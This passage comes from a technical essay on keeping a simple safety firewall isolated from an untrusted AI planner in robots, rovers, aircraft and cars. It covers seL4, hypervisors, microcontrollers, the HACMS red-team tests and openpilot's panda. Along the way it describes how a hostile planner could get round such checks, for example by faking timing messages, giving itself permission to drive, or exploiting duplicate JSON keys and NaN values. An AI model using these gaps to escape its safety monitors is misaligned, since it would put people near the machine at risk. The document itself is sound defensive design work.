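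This monitor tests the pendulum's current state, but the guarantee depends on the state that the next command will produce. One bad voltage could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state beyond recovery before the monitor runs again. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires simulating one step ahead. They left the simulation out because time and resources were limited and because the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and they report that this failure never occurred in extensive experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled the ellipsoid's boundary without finding states that the monitor would wrongly accept, but they concede that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. These tests may be enough for a network trained to balance a pole, but a hostile planner would look for the voltage that does the most harm.

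The control task runs every 4 ms. In 10,000 samples, the trip from the safe side to the network and back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest one finished 24 microseconds before the deadline. That maximum is a measurement, not a proven limit, and most of the trip depends on Linux, whose timing is hard to predict. But the monitor checks whether the network's message is fresh, so a late answer should reduce performance without affecting safety. The safe side's own steps, such as reading the sensors or computing xᵀPx, each took less than 4 microseconds.

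The other machine, a small four-wheeled vehicle with a top speed of about 3 m/s, is closer to the delivery rover. It drove along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. The safe virtual machine owns the network port for the LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, and the USB port that leads to the motors. The rich virtual machine owns a separate USB port for the camera and a separate network port for wireless access. Two one-way buffers connect the virtual machines. The monitor uses only LiDAR distances, not camera images, so it does not depend on a neural network to detect obstacles.

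Nesti and colleagues defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle in front or to the sides. If the obstacle is beyond all three zones, the rover carries out the network's command unchanged. The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, which then waits for a person to acknowledge the stop. They tested the worst case for the frontal distances by commanding the rover towards a wall at nearly full speed, and the zones left enough room to brake. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms LiDAR period.

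The side zones are weaker because the team made them smaller to keep the rover from stopping constantly in a corridor only about two metres wide. The team argues that the smaller zones are enough because the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s. But that limit is part of the untrusted component, so anyone who takes over the Linux side can remove it.

In the simulated attack, an outside user sent the Linux side a multiplier of 2, which raised the network's maximum speed to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave and came close to the walls, and the safe controller slowed it in the outer and middle zones. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

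This is a useful test of the speed check, but it provides little evidence about the hypervisor. Nesti and colleagues write that it "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The attacker changed a number that the Linux side was always allowed to send, and did not use root access on that side to attack CLARE, redirect a device or reach memory outside the buffers. Fokou's injected tool calls had the same limitation because they also began at the check.

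The experiments show that isolation adds little delay. In over 99% of 10,000 runs, a 64-byte message made the round trip between the two machines within 10 microseconds. That is negligible compared with the rover's 100 ms period and small even compared with the pendulum's 4 ms period.

The added complexity was a bigger drawback. The rover's safe machine needed two cores because it also runs Linux and ROS 2, mainly to use ready-made LiDAR and motor drivers. The trusted computing base therefore includes a full Linux kernel again. This kernel is much less exposed than in the two-process design, because the planner can't make system calls to it and can only write to a buffer, but a kernel bug could still stop the firewall. Assigning the ports took several attempts, and the team traced some unexpected behaviour to ROS 2.

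### What the seL4 proofs establish

A planner with root access to its own virtual machine can still attack the hypervisor, and a larger hypervisor gives it more code to attack. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, says that common hypervisors such as Xen and KVM have hundreds of thousands of lines of trusted code, and that researchers regularly report serious flaws in Xen.

The group's own answer is seL4, a kernel small enough to prove correct. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*) and can act as a separation kernel and as a hypervisor that runs whole Linux systems. The kernel leaves out everything that can run with less privilege, including drivers, file systems and most of the software that supports a virtual machine. Each virtual machine has its own copy of that support software, and seL4 confines the copy along with the guest, so a planner that took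 over its copy would still be inside its own partition.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token, stored by the kernel, that identifies an object and what its holder may do with it. A program without a capability for the motor bus cannot refer to the bus, and root access in a Linux guest doesn't create that capability.

The kernel's proof consists of several theorems, each building on the last. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the central one as functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code never does anything its formal specification does not predict. This rules out many kinds of bugs, such as writing past the end of an array. The initial proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. On some processors, another proof extends the result to the compiled program,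 so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A correct implementation of an insecure specification would still be insecure, so the team also proved security properties of the specification. Authority confinement means that no component can gain more access than the system's policy allows. Integrity means that a component can change only the data the policy allows it to change. If the only right the rover's policy gives the planner's partition outside itself is to send messages to the firewall, then according to Klein and colleagues, the planner can change at most the firewall's message buffer and the state of the receiving thread outside its partition. Confidentiality means that a component can learn nothing about another without permission.

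For a speed limit, integrity matters most, because a planner defeats the firewall by changing the limit of 1.5 but gains nothing by reading it. Confidentiality becomes important once the firewall holds secret keys.

None of these theorems covers the firewall itself. A firewall that accepts 15 m/s because of a misplaced decimal point will still accept it on seL4. The theorems also don't show that the policy is sensible. If the builders grant the planner's partition access to the motor bus, seL4 will allow that access. A system can involve tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so such mistakes are easy to make when configuring it by hand. Klein and colleagues reduce the risk with CAmkES, a tool that takes a diagram of components and connections and generates the detailed configuration, along with a proof that the two match.

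### What the proofs assume

Like any proof about a computer, seL4's depends on assumptions about parts it does not cover, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists them in full. The hardware must work as its formal model predicts. The roughly 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for Arm processors must be correct, and so must the management of caches and address-translation hardware. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

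The assumption about DMA is the most problematic for a robot. The proofs require that devices with direct memory access are absent or behave properly, but the rover's camera has such access and the planner controls its driver. In practice, builders use an IOMMU to confine the camera. However, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account. The proofs therefore don't cover the IOMMU that is meant to protect the firewall's memory from the camera, and the builders have to check its settings by other means.

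The proofs also apply only when seL4 runs on a single core, while a neural planner usually needs several. Researchers are working on a verified multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Until the multikernel's proof is complete, builders who give the firewall its own core lose the full proof.

On a single core, the planner and the firewall must share processor time. A firewall whose check takes microseconds can have a higher priority than the planner. Trusted tasks that run longer need finer control, and one version of seL4 can limit a program to a fixed share of the processor. Heiser gives the example of a network driver that is allowed to use 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves a control loop enough time to meet its deadline. That version is still unverified, and he expects its proof in 2027.

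Despite these gaps, the proofs are useful because they greatly reduce what a reviewer has to worry about. A reviewer of seL4 can concentrate on start-up code, assembly code, hardware and device settings rather than every line, as with an ordinary hypervisor, though a capable attacker would look in those same places.

### The attacks on the Little Bird helicopter

The best practical test of this approach came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme's largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter's mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera, and its flight computer moves the controls.

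In 2013 a red team of professional attackers hired by DARPA examined the original version. Boeing had designed this version for safety, and its engineers had thought it immune to cyber-attack. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised it within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers went from the helicopter's computer system to the flight computer and controlled everything. They could have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

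Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first moved all the existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this step alone adds no security, because an attacker inside that machine still has access to everything. A rover with its planner and firewall in the same virtual machine would be no more secure. Security improved when the engineers split the software up. They kept the camera software on Linux in its own virtual machine and rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4, each in its own partition.

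DARPA gave the red team six weeks with the rebuilt system, along with the design documents, source code and compiled programs, and the team failed to break in. The researchers then gave it root access to the camera's virtual machine, as though an earlier attack on the old software there had succeeded. The attackers still could not reach any other partition or disrupt anything outside the camera system. The worst they could do was send false data to the mission manager, which therefore has to check what it receives.

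In February 2017 the team repeated the exercise in flight, with test pilots on board. In one attack, a maintenance device plugged into a USB socket injected a virus that tried to spread to the rest of the mission software. Another attack started in the camera software and tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Neither affected the safe operation of the aircraft.

This is much stronger evidence for a firewall designer than the doubled speed in the corridor, because the attackers had root access and targeted the boundary itself. The attack also tests what proofs leave out, and Klein and colleagues wanted it partly to reveal assumptions the research team had missed.

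The result has limits. seL4 did not provide all of the isolation, since the flight computer was separate hardware throughout. That computer ran VxWorks, an operating system without such proofs, which the designers accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. The programme also dealt with whether a command came from an authorised operator, who was free to crash the aircraft, so it did not test a check on whether commands were safe. DARPA's claim that the design "mathematically guaranteed" the attackers would stay in the camera partition is true only under the assumptions of the proofs. The red team reported more cautiously that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack" and that it had found no breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

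Six weeks is a long time for a penetration test, but a planner looking for ways around its firewall would have the machine's whole working life. Heiser also describes a public challenge at the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, which nobody managed to do.

### seL4 since 2025

In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Proofs of correctness and integrity already existed for that architecture. This matters for robots because many of their computers use such chips and the verified configuration supports virtual machines. The older configurations with complete security proofs do not, according to the project's list.

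The single-core restriction has limited recent work on aircraft. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how the aerospace company Collins ran its RapidEdge autonomy software, unmodified, in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. RapidEdge coordinates several drones and sends speed and steering guidance to an autopilot, so it acts as a planner. Running on seL4, it completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computing board. But the software needs more than one core for full performance, and seL4's multicore support was unfinished. Collins put one virtual machine on seL4 and ran two of the applications elsewhere in the simulation. It listed a firewall and a monitor of the software's behaviour as next steps.

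Drivers have become less of an obstacle to building on seL4. A bare kernel has no file system, network software or drivers, and Heiser says building a good system on seL4 used to require rare expertise. LionsOS, an open-source operating system from his university, supplies these parts as small separate components. Its driver for one common Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux, and was written by a second-year student. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside its own virtual machine, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because the driver brings so much code with it. That advice would apply to the rover's motor driver.

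seL4 has also reached mass production. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60.

### NVIDIA's Halos OS

NVIDIA, whose chips run many robot planners, launched a newer commercial option, Halos for Robotics, in the summer of 2026. Its software layer, Halos OS, runs on a computing module called IGX Thor. James (2026), in *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*, reports that the first adopter is Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit.

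The name covers two configurations, according to NVIDIA. One runs only Linux on the main processors. The other adds a hypervisor, with Linux and the AI software in one virtual machine and safety functions in another, which runs QNX, a commercial real-time operating system. Only the configuration with QNX has the kind of partition that Nesti and colleagues built. In the Linux-only version, only a process boundary would isolate a firewall on the main processors. Both versions were in early access at launch.

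The hardware includes an SMMU for the processors and the graphics unit, and filters on the chip's internal network. These are the right components for confining devices, but a builder also needs to know how the hypervisor configures them, and NVIDIA provides its application note on safety use only under a non-disclosure agreement.

In its material for cars, NVIDIA says the hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures can't reach the vehicle's controls. The public evidence for this concerns accidental faults, not attackers. NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief rates the platform by safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 in the standard IEC 61508. It describes the software's development process as compatible with level 3 and the main chip's protection against random hardware faults as compatible with level 2. Neither the brief nor the launch announcement gives a proof of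 isolation or reports an attempt, like the HACMS team's, to break out of the Linux machine with root access.

The same chip also contains a "safety island", a small group of processors with its own memory, power supply and clocks. The island is rated level 3 for random faults. In NVIDIA's published example, a system uses fixed cameras to monitor a warehouse and decides when a forklift must slow down or stop. It runs the final decision on the safety island, outside both virtual machines.

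## What does a separate microcontroller add?

Rushby's criterion was that a shared computer should behave like separate machines with a few known cables between them. Builders can also use physically separate machines. On the rover, the planner stays on its computer and the firewall moves to a microcontroller. The builders connect the motor controllers only to the microcontroller, and a serial cable carries the planner's proposals to the microcontroller and wheel speeds back to the planner.

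### What leaves the trusted computing base

A separate microcontroller keeps the speed limit of 1.5 m/s in memory that the planner's processor cannot address. A process boundary fails if someone rewrites the page tables, and a hypervisor fails if someone configures the IOMMU wrongly, but neither change exposes memory on another chip. An attacker with root access, or even one who has broken out of a hypervisor, can reach the microcontroller only by sending bytes down the cable. The planner's operating system, the hypervisor, the shared caches and the main memory are therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base.

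The planner also can't take processor time from the firewall, even by using every core of its own computer. The watchdog now runs on the microcontroller too, so it still works if the planner's computer freezes.

With a separate microcontroller, the builders also have to trust its hardware, its firmware (the program stored on the chip) and the procedure for updating that firmware, because anyone who can replace the firmware can replace the firewall.

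A separate microcontroller still shares some hardware with the planner's computer. Both usually run from one battery, so a heavy load on the planner's graphics processor might pull the voltage low enough to reset the microcontroller. The motor controllers should therefore stop the wheels whenever the firewall stops sending messages. The chips may also share a circuit board, and the cable between them can break or be flooded with junk messages. Sharing a sensor is more dangerous, because an attacker on the planner's computer can falsify any distance readings that pass through that computer.

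### Microcontrollers, FPGAs and safety islands

An external microcontroller is the traditional choice in industrial robots. Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) describes a layout in which one processor runs the application and two separate devices check it, each with its own data, clock and power paths. Builders can inspect this separation by looking at the board and counting the wires between the chips.

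A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the builder configures after manufacture. The builder can implement the check as a circuit, which makes its timing highly predictable because there is no operating system underneath and no other program competing for time. But complicated arithmetic takes up a lot of the chip, and anyone who can load a new configuration can change the check.

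A safety island, like the one in NVIDIA's IGX Thor, puts the firewall on the same chip as the planner's processors. Texas Instruments, which sells chips for both layouts, says integrating safety functions this way reduces size and cost. It lists isolated power and clock domains, hardware diagnostics and freedom from interference among the features such a chip needs. An island can also have a fast path to the main processors. But a builder can't see the boundary and has to rely on the manufacturer's account of which parts of the chip can reach the island.

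Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose a larger role for FPGAs, as a layer between a group of AI agents and the vehicles they direct. Software would reduce each message to a compact token with fields such as topic, sender, confidence level and expiry time. The FPGA would release an action only if the tokens arrived in the right time window and any required human approval was present. The proposal is conceptual, with no prototype or measurements. It is also weak against a hostile planner, which can write any confidence level into its own tokens. A firewall would have to rely on a separate layer of the design, near the actuators, for physical limits on quantities such as thrust.

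### System-Level Simplex

Early Simplex systems ran the complex controller, the simple controller and the switching logic as programs on one computer, so an operating system crash could stop all three. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that even a formally verified version of such a program remains vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor. Their System-Level Simplex Architecture moves the simple controller and the switching logic to an FPGA and leaves the complex controller on the ordinary processor.

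They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by moving its base. The design coped with faults they deliberately introduced into the control software and the operating system. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker.

In a pacemaker, the simple controller has to move to the FPGA along with the check. A rover can stop when its planner fails, but a patient may need the next heartbeat, so the FPGA must be able to pace the heart without the main processor. Engineers call this property fail-operational.

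Moving the logic into hardware doesn't make it correct. Bak and colleagues built tools that check a description of the architecture and generate the hardware code from it. In his thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (2009), Bak used model checking on the decision logic for an industrial machine. Model checking automatically searches a model's possible states for any that break a rule. It is practical here because the decision logic is much smaller than the controller it supervises.

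These were tests against faults. An operating system that crashes doesn't study the FPGA and choose its next message accordingly, as an attacker might.

### Secure System Simplex and the timing monitor

The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) used the same layout to defend against attackers. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2013) was a response to Stuxnet, a worm that had reprogrammed industrial controllers to drive motors outside their safe range. In one sequence, motors that normally ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz went up to 1,410 Hz and then down to 2 Hz.

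The team again used an inverted pendulum. An Intel computer with Linux ran the complex controller 50 times a second. The FPGA held the simple controller and the decision logic. Only the FPGA connected to the sensors and the motor, through a small Arduino board. The computer read the sensor values from the FPGA's memory and wrote its proposed command to the same memory. On each cycle, the decision logic used the rod's angle and the cart's position to choose between that command and the simple controller's.

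The new part was a second check, on the computer itself. Simple control code takes almost the same time on every run, so code added by an intruder should show up as a delay. In 100,000 runs the controller mostly took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a spread of about 0.6 microseconds. The computer sent the FPGA a short message when the control task started and another when it ended. If the second message came less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds after the first, the FPGA switched to the simple controller. The FPGA also timed the idle task, which runs when no other task is running, so that an intruder could not run code there unnoticed.

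In the first attack test, Mohan and colleagues added a loop of meaningless arithmetic to the controller. Even one pass through the loop pushed the running time outside the permitted band. In the second test, they assumed the attacker had defeated the timing monitor, for instance by gaining root access, and they sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest. The ordinary Simplex check on the rod and cart detected this after five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, and the pendulum stayed safe. (A table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 Hz take 100.) The timing monitor can react within 5.7 microseconds, more than 10,000 times faster.

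The second test matters more for a safety firewall, because the first depends on an intruder who doesn't try to hide. The monitored computer sends the timing messages itself, so an attacker with root access could try to send them on schedule. Mohan and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest letting the FPGA read the processor's instruction count directly. The prototype also timed only one core. Linux and ordinary programs ran on two others, and a hostile program there would probably have gone unnoticed until it interfered with the control task.

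A neural planner would be hard to monitor this way. S3A assumes code with simple control flow, no loops of unknown length and very steady timing, which the team achieved only by disabling interrupts and switching off a neighbouring core. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment on a hypervisor, the round trip to a neural network varied by more than 3.6 milliseconds, about 6,000 times the 0.6-microsecond band. A language model's running time also depends on how much text it produces. The rover's builders would do better to time the arrival of proposals with a watchdog than to monitor the planner's internal timing.

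The physical check protects only against dangers its designers thought of. Mohan and colleagues concede that Stuxnet's commands would pass if their decision logic didn't monitor the motor frequencies that Stuxnet used. They also assume that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted hardware and that nobody updates the system remotely. These assumptions are reasonable for a power plant but less so for a fleet of delivery rovers.

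### openpilot's panda

Drivers already use a design of this kind on public roads. comma.ai's openpilot is driver-assistance software that can steer, accelerate and brake many ordinary cars using a neural network and a camera, while the driver has to watch the road throughout. Its steering and braking messages have to pass through a microcontroller board called the panda, which connects openpilot's computer to the car's CAN bus, the shared wiring that carries messages between the car's control units.

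According to the documentation for *opendbc*, comma.ai's software library for communicating with cars, the panda starts in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing to the car. The connected computer then has to select a safety mode, which determines which messages the panda lets through. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing everything that isn't explicitly permitted. One mode permits all output, but comma.ai disables it in released firmware, and developers who want it have to compile and install their own version. Because the connected computer selects the mode, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to choose among the remaining modes, including one written for a different car.

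The most important variable in a safety mode is `controls_allowed`. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older comma.ai blog post, explains that it becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake must also make it false immediately. While it is false, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages, whatever the neural network outputs.

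On some Hyundai cars, openpilot can send messages that imitate the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. comma.ai's test code for these cars, *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, requires the panda to let through only two of them. "Resume" may pass while controls are allowed, and "cancel" may pass while cruise control is on, but the panda must refuse "set". If it let every button message through, openpilot could turn on cruise control by itself, which would make "controls_allowed" true and so let the planner give itself permission to drive.

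The panda also limits the size of permitted commands. comma.ai's current safety page, *Safety*, says that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The steering limits, which follow international standards for driver assistance, are such that the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration a were constant, then

1 = ½ · a · 0.9²

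and a would be about 2.5 m/s², a quarter of the acceleration of a falling object. Behind the panda there is another layer, because openpilot uses messages that carmakers designed for driver assistance, and the car applies its own limits to these.

Everything that requires an understanding of the road stays on the main computer. The panda has no camera, so it can't detect whether a gentle turn follows the lane or leaves it. It also has no fallback controller of its own, so the driver fills that role. According to the blog post, doing nothing is always safe in a system like openpilot because the driver is there to take over. The panda limits openpilot's commands until the driver intervenes, then blocks them.

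That makes the driver's attention part of the safety design, and the software that checks it runs on the main computer. comma.ai writes in the blog post that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", or on anything else running on the main computer it used at the time. This fairly describes the panda's limits, but in the same post comma.ai lists an attentive driver as the first of three safety principles and tells people who modify openpilot to leave the driver-monitoring code alone. If an attacker disabled that code, the panda would still give the driver 0.9 seconds per metre, but a driver looking at a phone might not react in time. A rover with nobody on board can't rely on a driver's attention, so its microcontroller has to brake by itself.

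comma.ai publishes the panda's safety code and tests it heavily. Automatic tools check it against MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer programs in the language C, and tests for each supported car must between them run every line. To test the MISRA check itself, comma.ai plants errors in the code and sees whether the check notices them. This gives much weaker assurance than seL4's proofs, since a test can run a line without trying the one input that breaks it. But the code is small enough for this kind of scrutiny, which no one could give to openpilot's neural network.

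Owners can also change the code. comma.ai requires anyone who distributes a version with altered safety code to keep and pass the full set of tests, and to drop the openpilot name. It bans violators and their users from its servers. These rules may discourage careless developers, but they can't stop an attacker from installing different firmware.

### The cost in sensors, computing power and delay

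The panda's checks need little information. It can read the brake pedal and the car's speed from the CAN bus, and the rest is mostly comparison with fixed numbers. The rover's speed rule is just as simple. Its wall rule needs one multiplication and one division per proposal, which any microcontroller can do 100 times a second, but the builders also have to connect a distance sensor directly to the microcontroller. Mohan and colleagues similarly had to redirect their pendulum's sensors to the FPGA, because the pendulum came ready to connect to an ordinary computer.

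A rule about people needs far more powerful hardware, because a microcontroller usually can't run the neural network that finds them in a camera image. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule running on separate hardware for robots that work beside people. The hardware consists of two identical Rockchip RK3588 computers, each with eight processor cores, a neural-network accelerator, and its own memory, storage, watchdog and power domain. Both analyse camera images independently, and either can keep the protection running if the other fails. They exchange regular "heartbeat" messages, and each measures the other's supply voltage.

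Despite the title, no language model makes decisions while the robot runs. The team used one during design to turn a safety standard into a formula that engineers could check:

d ≥ v · T + 1.5 · b

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, v the highest speed at which they could approach each other, T the delay from camera to decision, and b the robot's braking distance. The team measured more than 10,000 cycles across three scenes. T averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and never exceeded 58. For the rover at 1.5 m/s, with a braking distance of 1.13 m and a person standing still, the formula requires about 1.8 m. The longest measured delay accounts for less than 9 cm of that.

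The team then injected faults. One computer detected a hung accelerator in 2 ms, a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms and a missing heartbeat in 52 ms. It took two seconds to react to a sensor fault, because the designers set that threshold to avoid false alarms. If the second computer's camera had also failed, the rover would travel three metres in that time. After a power fault or a lost heartbeat, the affected computer needed about 40 seconds to restart, during which the rover depended on a single computer.

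These results support the design against single hardware faults but provide no evidence about attackers, and the paper claims no certification. Each computer runs a neural network, so the safety component contains the kind of software that the firewall was supposed to keep out. The two computers are copies, so both may miss a person whom the network fails to recognise, and a break-in that works on one will probably work on the other. For the rover, a simple distance sensor on the microcontroller would cover less but be much easier to trust. It wouldn't need to distinguish a child from a lamp post, because the rover has to stop for both.

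Delay depends mainly on the link. On a serial cable that carries a million bits a second and uses ten bits per byte, a 64-byte message takes 0.64 milliseconds each way. A round trip therefore takes more than 100 times as long as the one Nesti and colleagues measured between virtual machines. This hardly matters on the rover, which travels only one millimetre in 0.64 milliseconds at full speed. A machine that needs thousands of corrections a second would need a faster link. The FPGA in S3A used PCIe, the fast connection inside ordinary computers, and each timing message took only 50 nanoseconds of processor time.

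### Process, hypervisor and microcontroller compared

The table assumes that the builders have left no other path to the motors.

| | Process | Hypervisor | Microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted components besides the check** | Kernel, every program that runs as root, processor and main memory | Hypervisor, its device and IOMMU settings, the firewall's own operating system, processor and main memory | The microcontroller, its firmware and update procedure, and its power supply |
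| **Adversaries resisted** | A faulty planner, and a manipulated one that can't run its own programs | Also an attacker or planner with root access to the planner's virtual machine, unless the hypervisor or its settings have a flaw | Also an attacker who controls the planner's whole computer, unless they can replace the firmware or exploit a flaw in how it reads messages |
| **Latency** | Low on average, but other programs can delay the firewall | About 10 microseconds for a 64-byte round trip (Nesti and colleagues) | About 1.3 milliseconds for a 64-byte round trip on a 1 Mbit/s serial cable, much less over PCIe |
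| **Cost** | No extra hardware | Reserved cores and memory, careful configuration, sometimes a different board | An extra chip, wiring, often its own sensors, and a second set of software to maintain |
| **Complexity of check** | Anything the main computer can run, including neural networks | Large checks, such as LiDAR processing, if the firewall has enough cores and its own sensors | Fixed limits and simple arithmetic on a few readings |

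## What should the planner be able to say to the firewall?

A process boundary, a hypervisor and a separate microcontroller all deliberately leave one path open, the command interface, because the planner needs it to send proposals to the firewall. A faulty planner sends its mistakes through this interface, and an attacker with root access on the planner's computer can send any bytes through it without first breaking the isolation. The firewall has to read whatever arrives, so the code that reads it is the one part of the trusted computing base that every adversary can reach.

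Proofs about the separation don't automatically cover that code. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report on the HACMS aircraft, gives an example from CAmkES, the tool that generates connections between components on seL4. The proofs about a generated connection assume that correct generated code is running at both ends. If one end might be running a malicious program instead, the proofs don't apply, and the component at the receiving end has to check that each message is well formed. This applies to components that communicate with a Linux guest, which is where the rover's planner would run.

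### Rules for a small command language

The rover needs only one command, which is to drive at a given speed while turning at a given rate. Stopping is the same command with both numbers set to zero. A separate "stop" command would give the firewall two messages with the same meaning and two pieces of code that have to agree. Every command should have exactly one valid encoding, so that no two programs can interpret the same message differently.

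Every message should also have the same length. If a message states its own length, the firewall uses a number chosen by the planner to decide how much memory to read, and a mistake in handling that number can expose or overwrite other data. Pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something, are more dangerous. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, describe an example in the image program ImageMagick. One isolation tool puts Ghostscript, a library with a history of serious flaws, in a separate process. But Ghostscript can still call an ImageMagick function that copies data, and it supplies both the destination address and the length. An attacker who controls Ghostscript can therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory, which defeats the isolation.

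File names, program code and free text cause a related problem. To find out what they mean, the firewall has to pass them to a file system, an interpreter or a language model, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Each field should have a defined unit and range. Whole numbers are safer than floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. That format includes a special value, "not a number", which is neither above nor below any limit. A firewall that refuses speeds greater than 1.5 would let it through.

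Finally, the firewall should reject any message that the definition doesn't explicitly allow.

### The rover's 32-byte message

| Field | Bytes | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 1 |
| Command | 1 | 1, meaning "drive" |
| Reserved | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence number | 4 | Higher than in the last accepted message |
| Time | 4 | A recent time, in milliseconds since start-up |
| Speed | 2 | 0 to 1,500 mm/s |
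| Turn rate | 2 | −1,000 to 1,000 mrad/s |
| Authentication tag | 16 | The value that the firewall computes for this message |

A turn rate of 1,000 milliradians per second is about 57 degrees per second. The sequence number and time let the firewall recognise old messages. The tag is a message authentication code, which both sides compute with a shared secret key. The tag takes up half the message, but 100 messages a second use only about 3% of the capacity of a serial cable that carries a million bits a second.

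The speed and turn-rate fields together can hold about 4.3 billion combinations. Only 1,501 × 2,001 = 3,003,501 of them are legal, or about one in 1,430. A test program that tried a million combinations a second could run the range check on all 4.3 billion in 72 minutes.

The reserved bytes must be zero. If the firewall ignored them, every command would have 65,536 valid encodings. A later version that gave those bytes a meaning might also misread whatever older planners had left there.

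The definition must also specify the order of the two bytes in each number. If the firewall reads them in the wrong order, a speed of 258 mm/s becomes 513 mm/s. Both speeds are within the allowed range, so a range check would not catch the error.

The firewall must check both ends of each range. The same two bytes can mean 65,036 or −500, depending on whether the program allows negative numbers. If the speed field allows negative numbers and the firewall checks only the upper limit, it will accept −500, and the rover may reverse into whoever is behind it. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) reports that such one-sided checks are common in automatically generated repairs, and gives the example of a patch that blocks negative positions in a list but not positions beyond its end.

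### Why not JSON or remote calls?

JSON, a text format for structured data, allows the same command to be written in many ways, and two programs can read one message differently. Many programmers would use it because every language has a library for it and people can read the messages. A rover command might be `{"speed": 1.2, "turn": 0}`, but the planner could also write the speed as 1.20 or 12e-1, reverse the fields or add any number of spaces. It could even include "speed" twice, first as 1.2 and then as 4. Some JSON libraries keep the first value and others the last. If the firewall's library keeps the first and the motor driver's keeps the last, the firewall approves 1.2 and the wheels turn at 4.

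A general remote-call interface, which lets one program run named functions in another, gives the planner even more choice. The builders then have to secure every function the planner can call, including any that an engineer added for calibration and forgot about.

Language-theoretic security offers a way to compare these formats. It treats valid messages as a language with a grammar, and a small program called a recogniser checks that each message belongs to the language before any other code acts on it. A fixed-length message needs only a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, reads each byte once and always finishes. JSON allows nested brackets to any depth, so its recogniser needs memory that grows with the nesting depth, which the sender controls.

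The HACMS team built a recogniser of the simpler kind for a CAN bus. According to Rockwell Collins, engineers described each permitted message as a regular expression, a pattern of allowed bytes. A tool translated these patterns into finite automata, a step supported by formal proofs, and then generated C code from the automata. The filter checked each message's identifier, ran the matching automaton and limited the number of messages that could pass per second. The team demonstrated it on messages from a GPS receiver but left it out of the final quadcopter, so the flight tests did not test how well it resists attack.

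### The checks in order

The rover's firewall can process each message in seven steps.

1. Copy the message once into memory that the planner cannot change, and drop it unless it is exactly 32 bytes long.
2. Compute the tag and compare it with the one in the message.
3. Check the version, the command and the reserved zeros.
4. Check that the sequence number and time are new.
5. Check the speed and turn rate against their ranges.
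6. Check the stopping distance, using the firewall's own distance sensor.
7. Write a new motor command from the two checked numbers, send it, store the sequence number and restart the watchdog.

If any check fails, the firewall drops the message and the fallback controller takes over.

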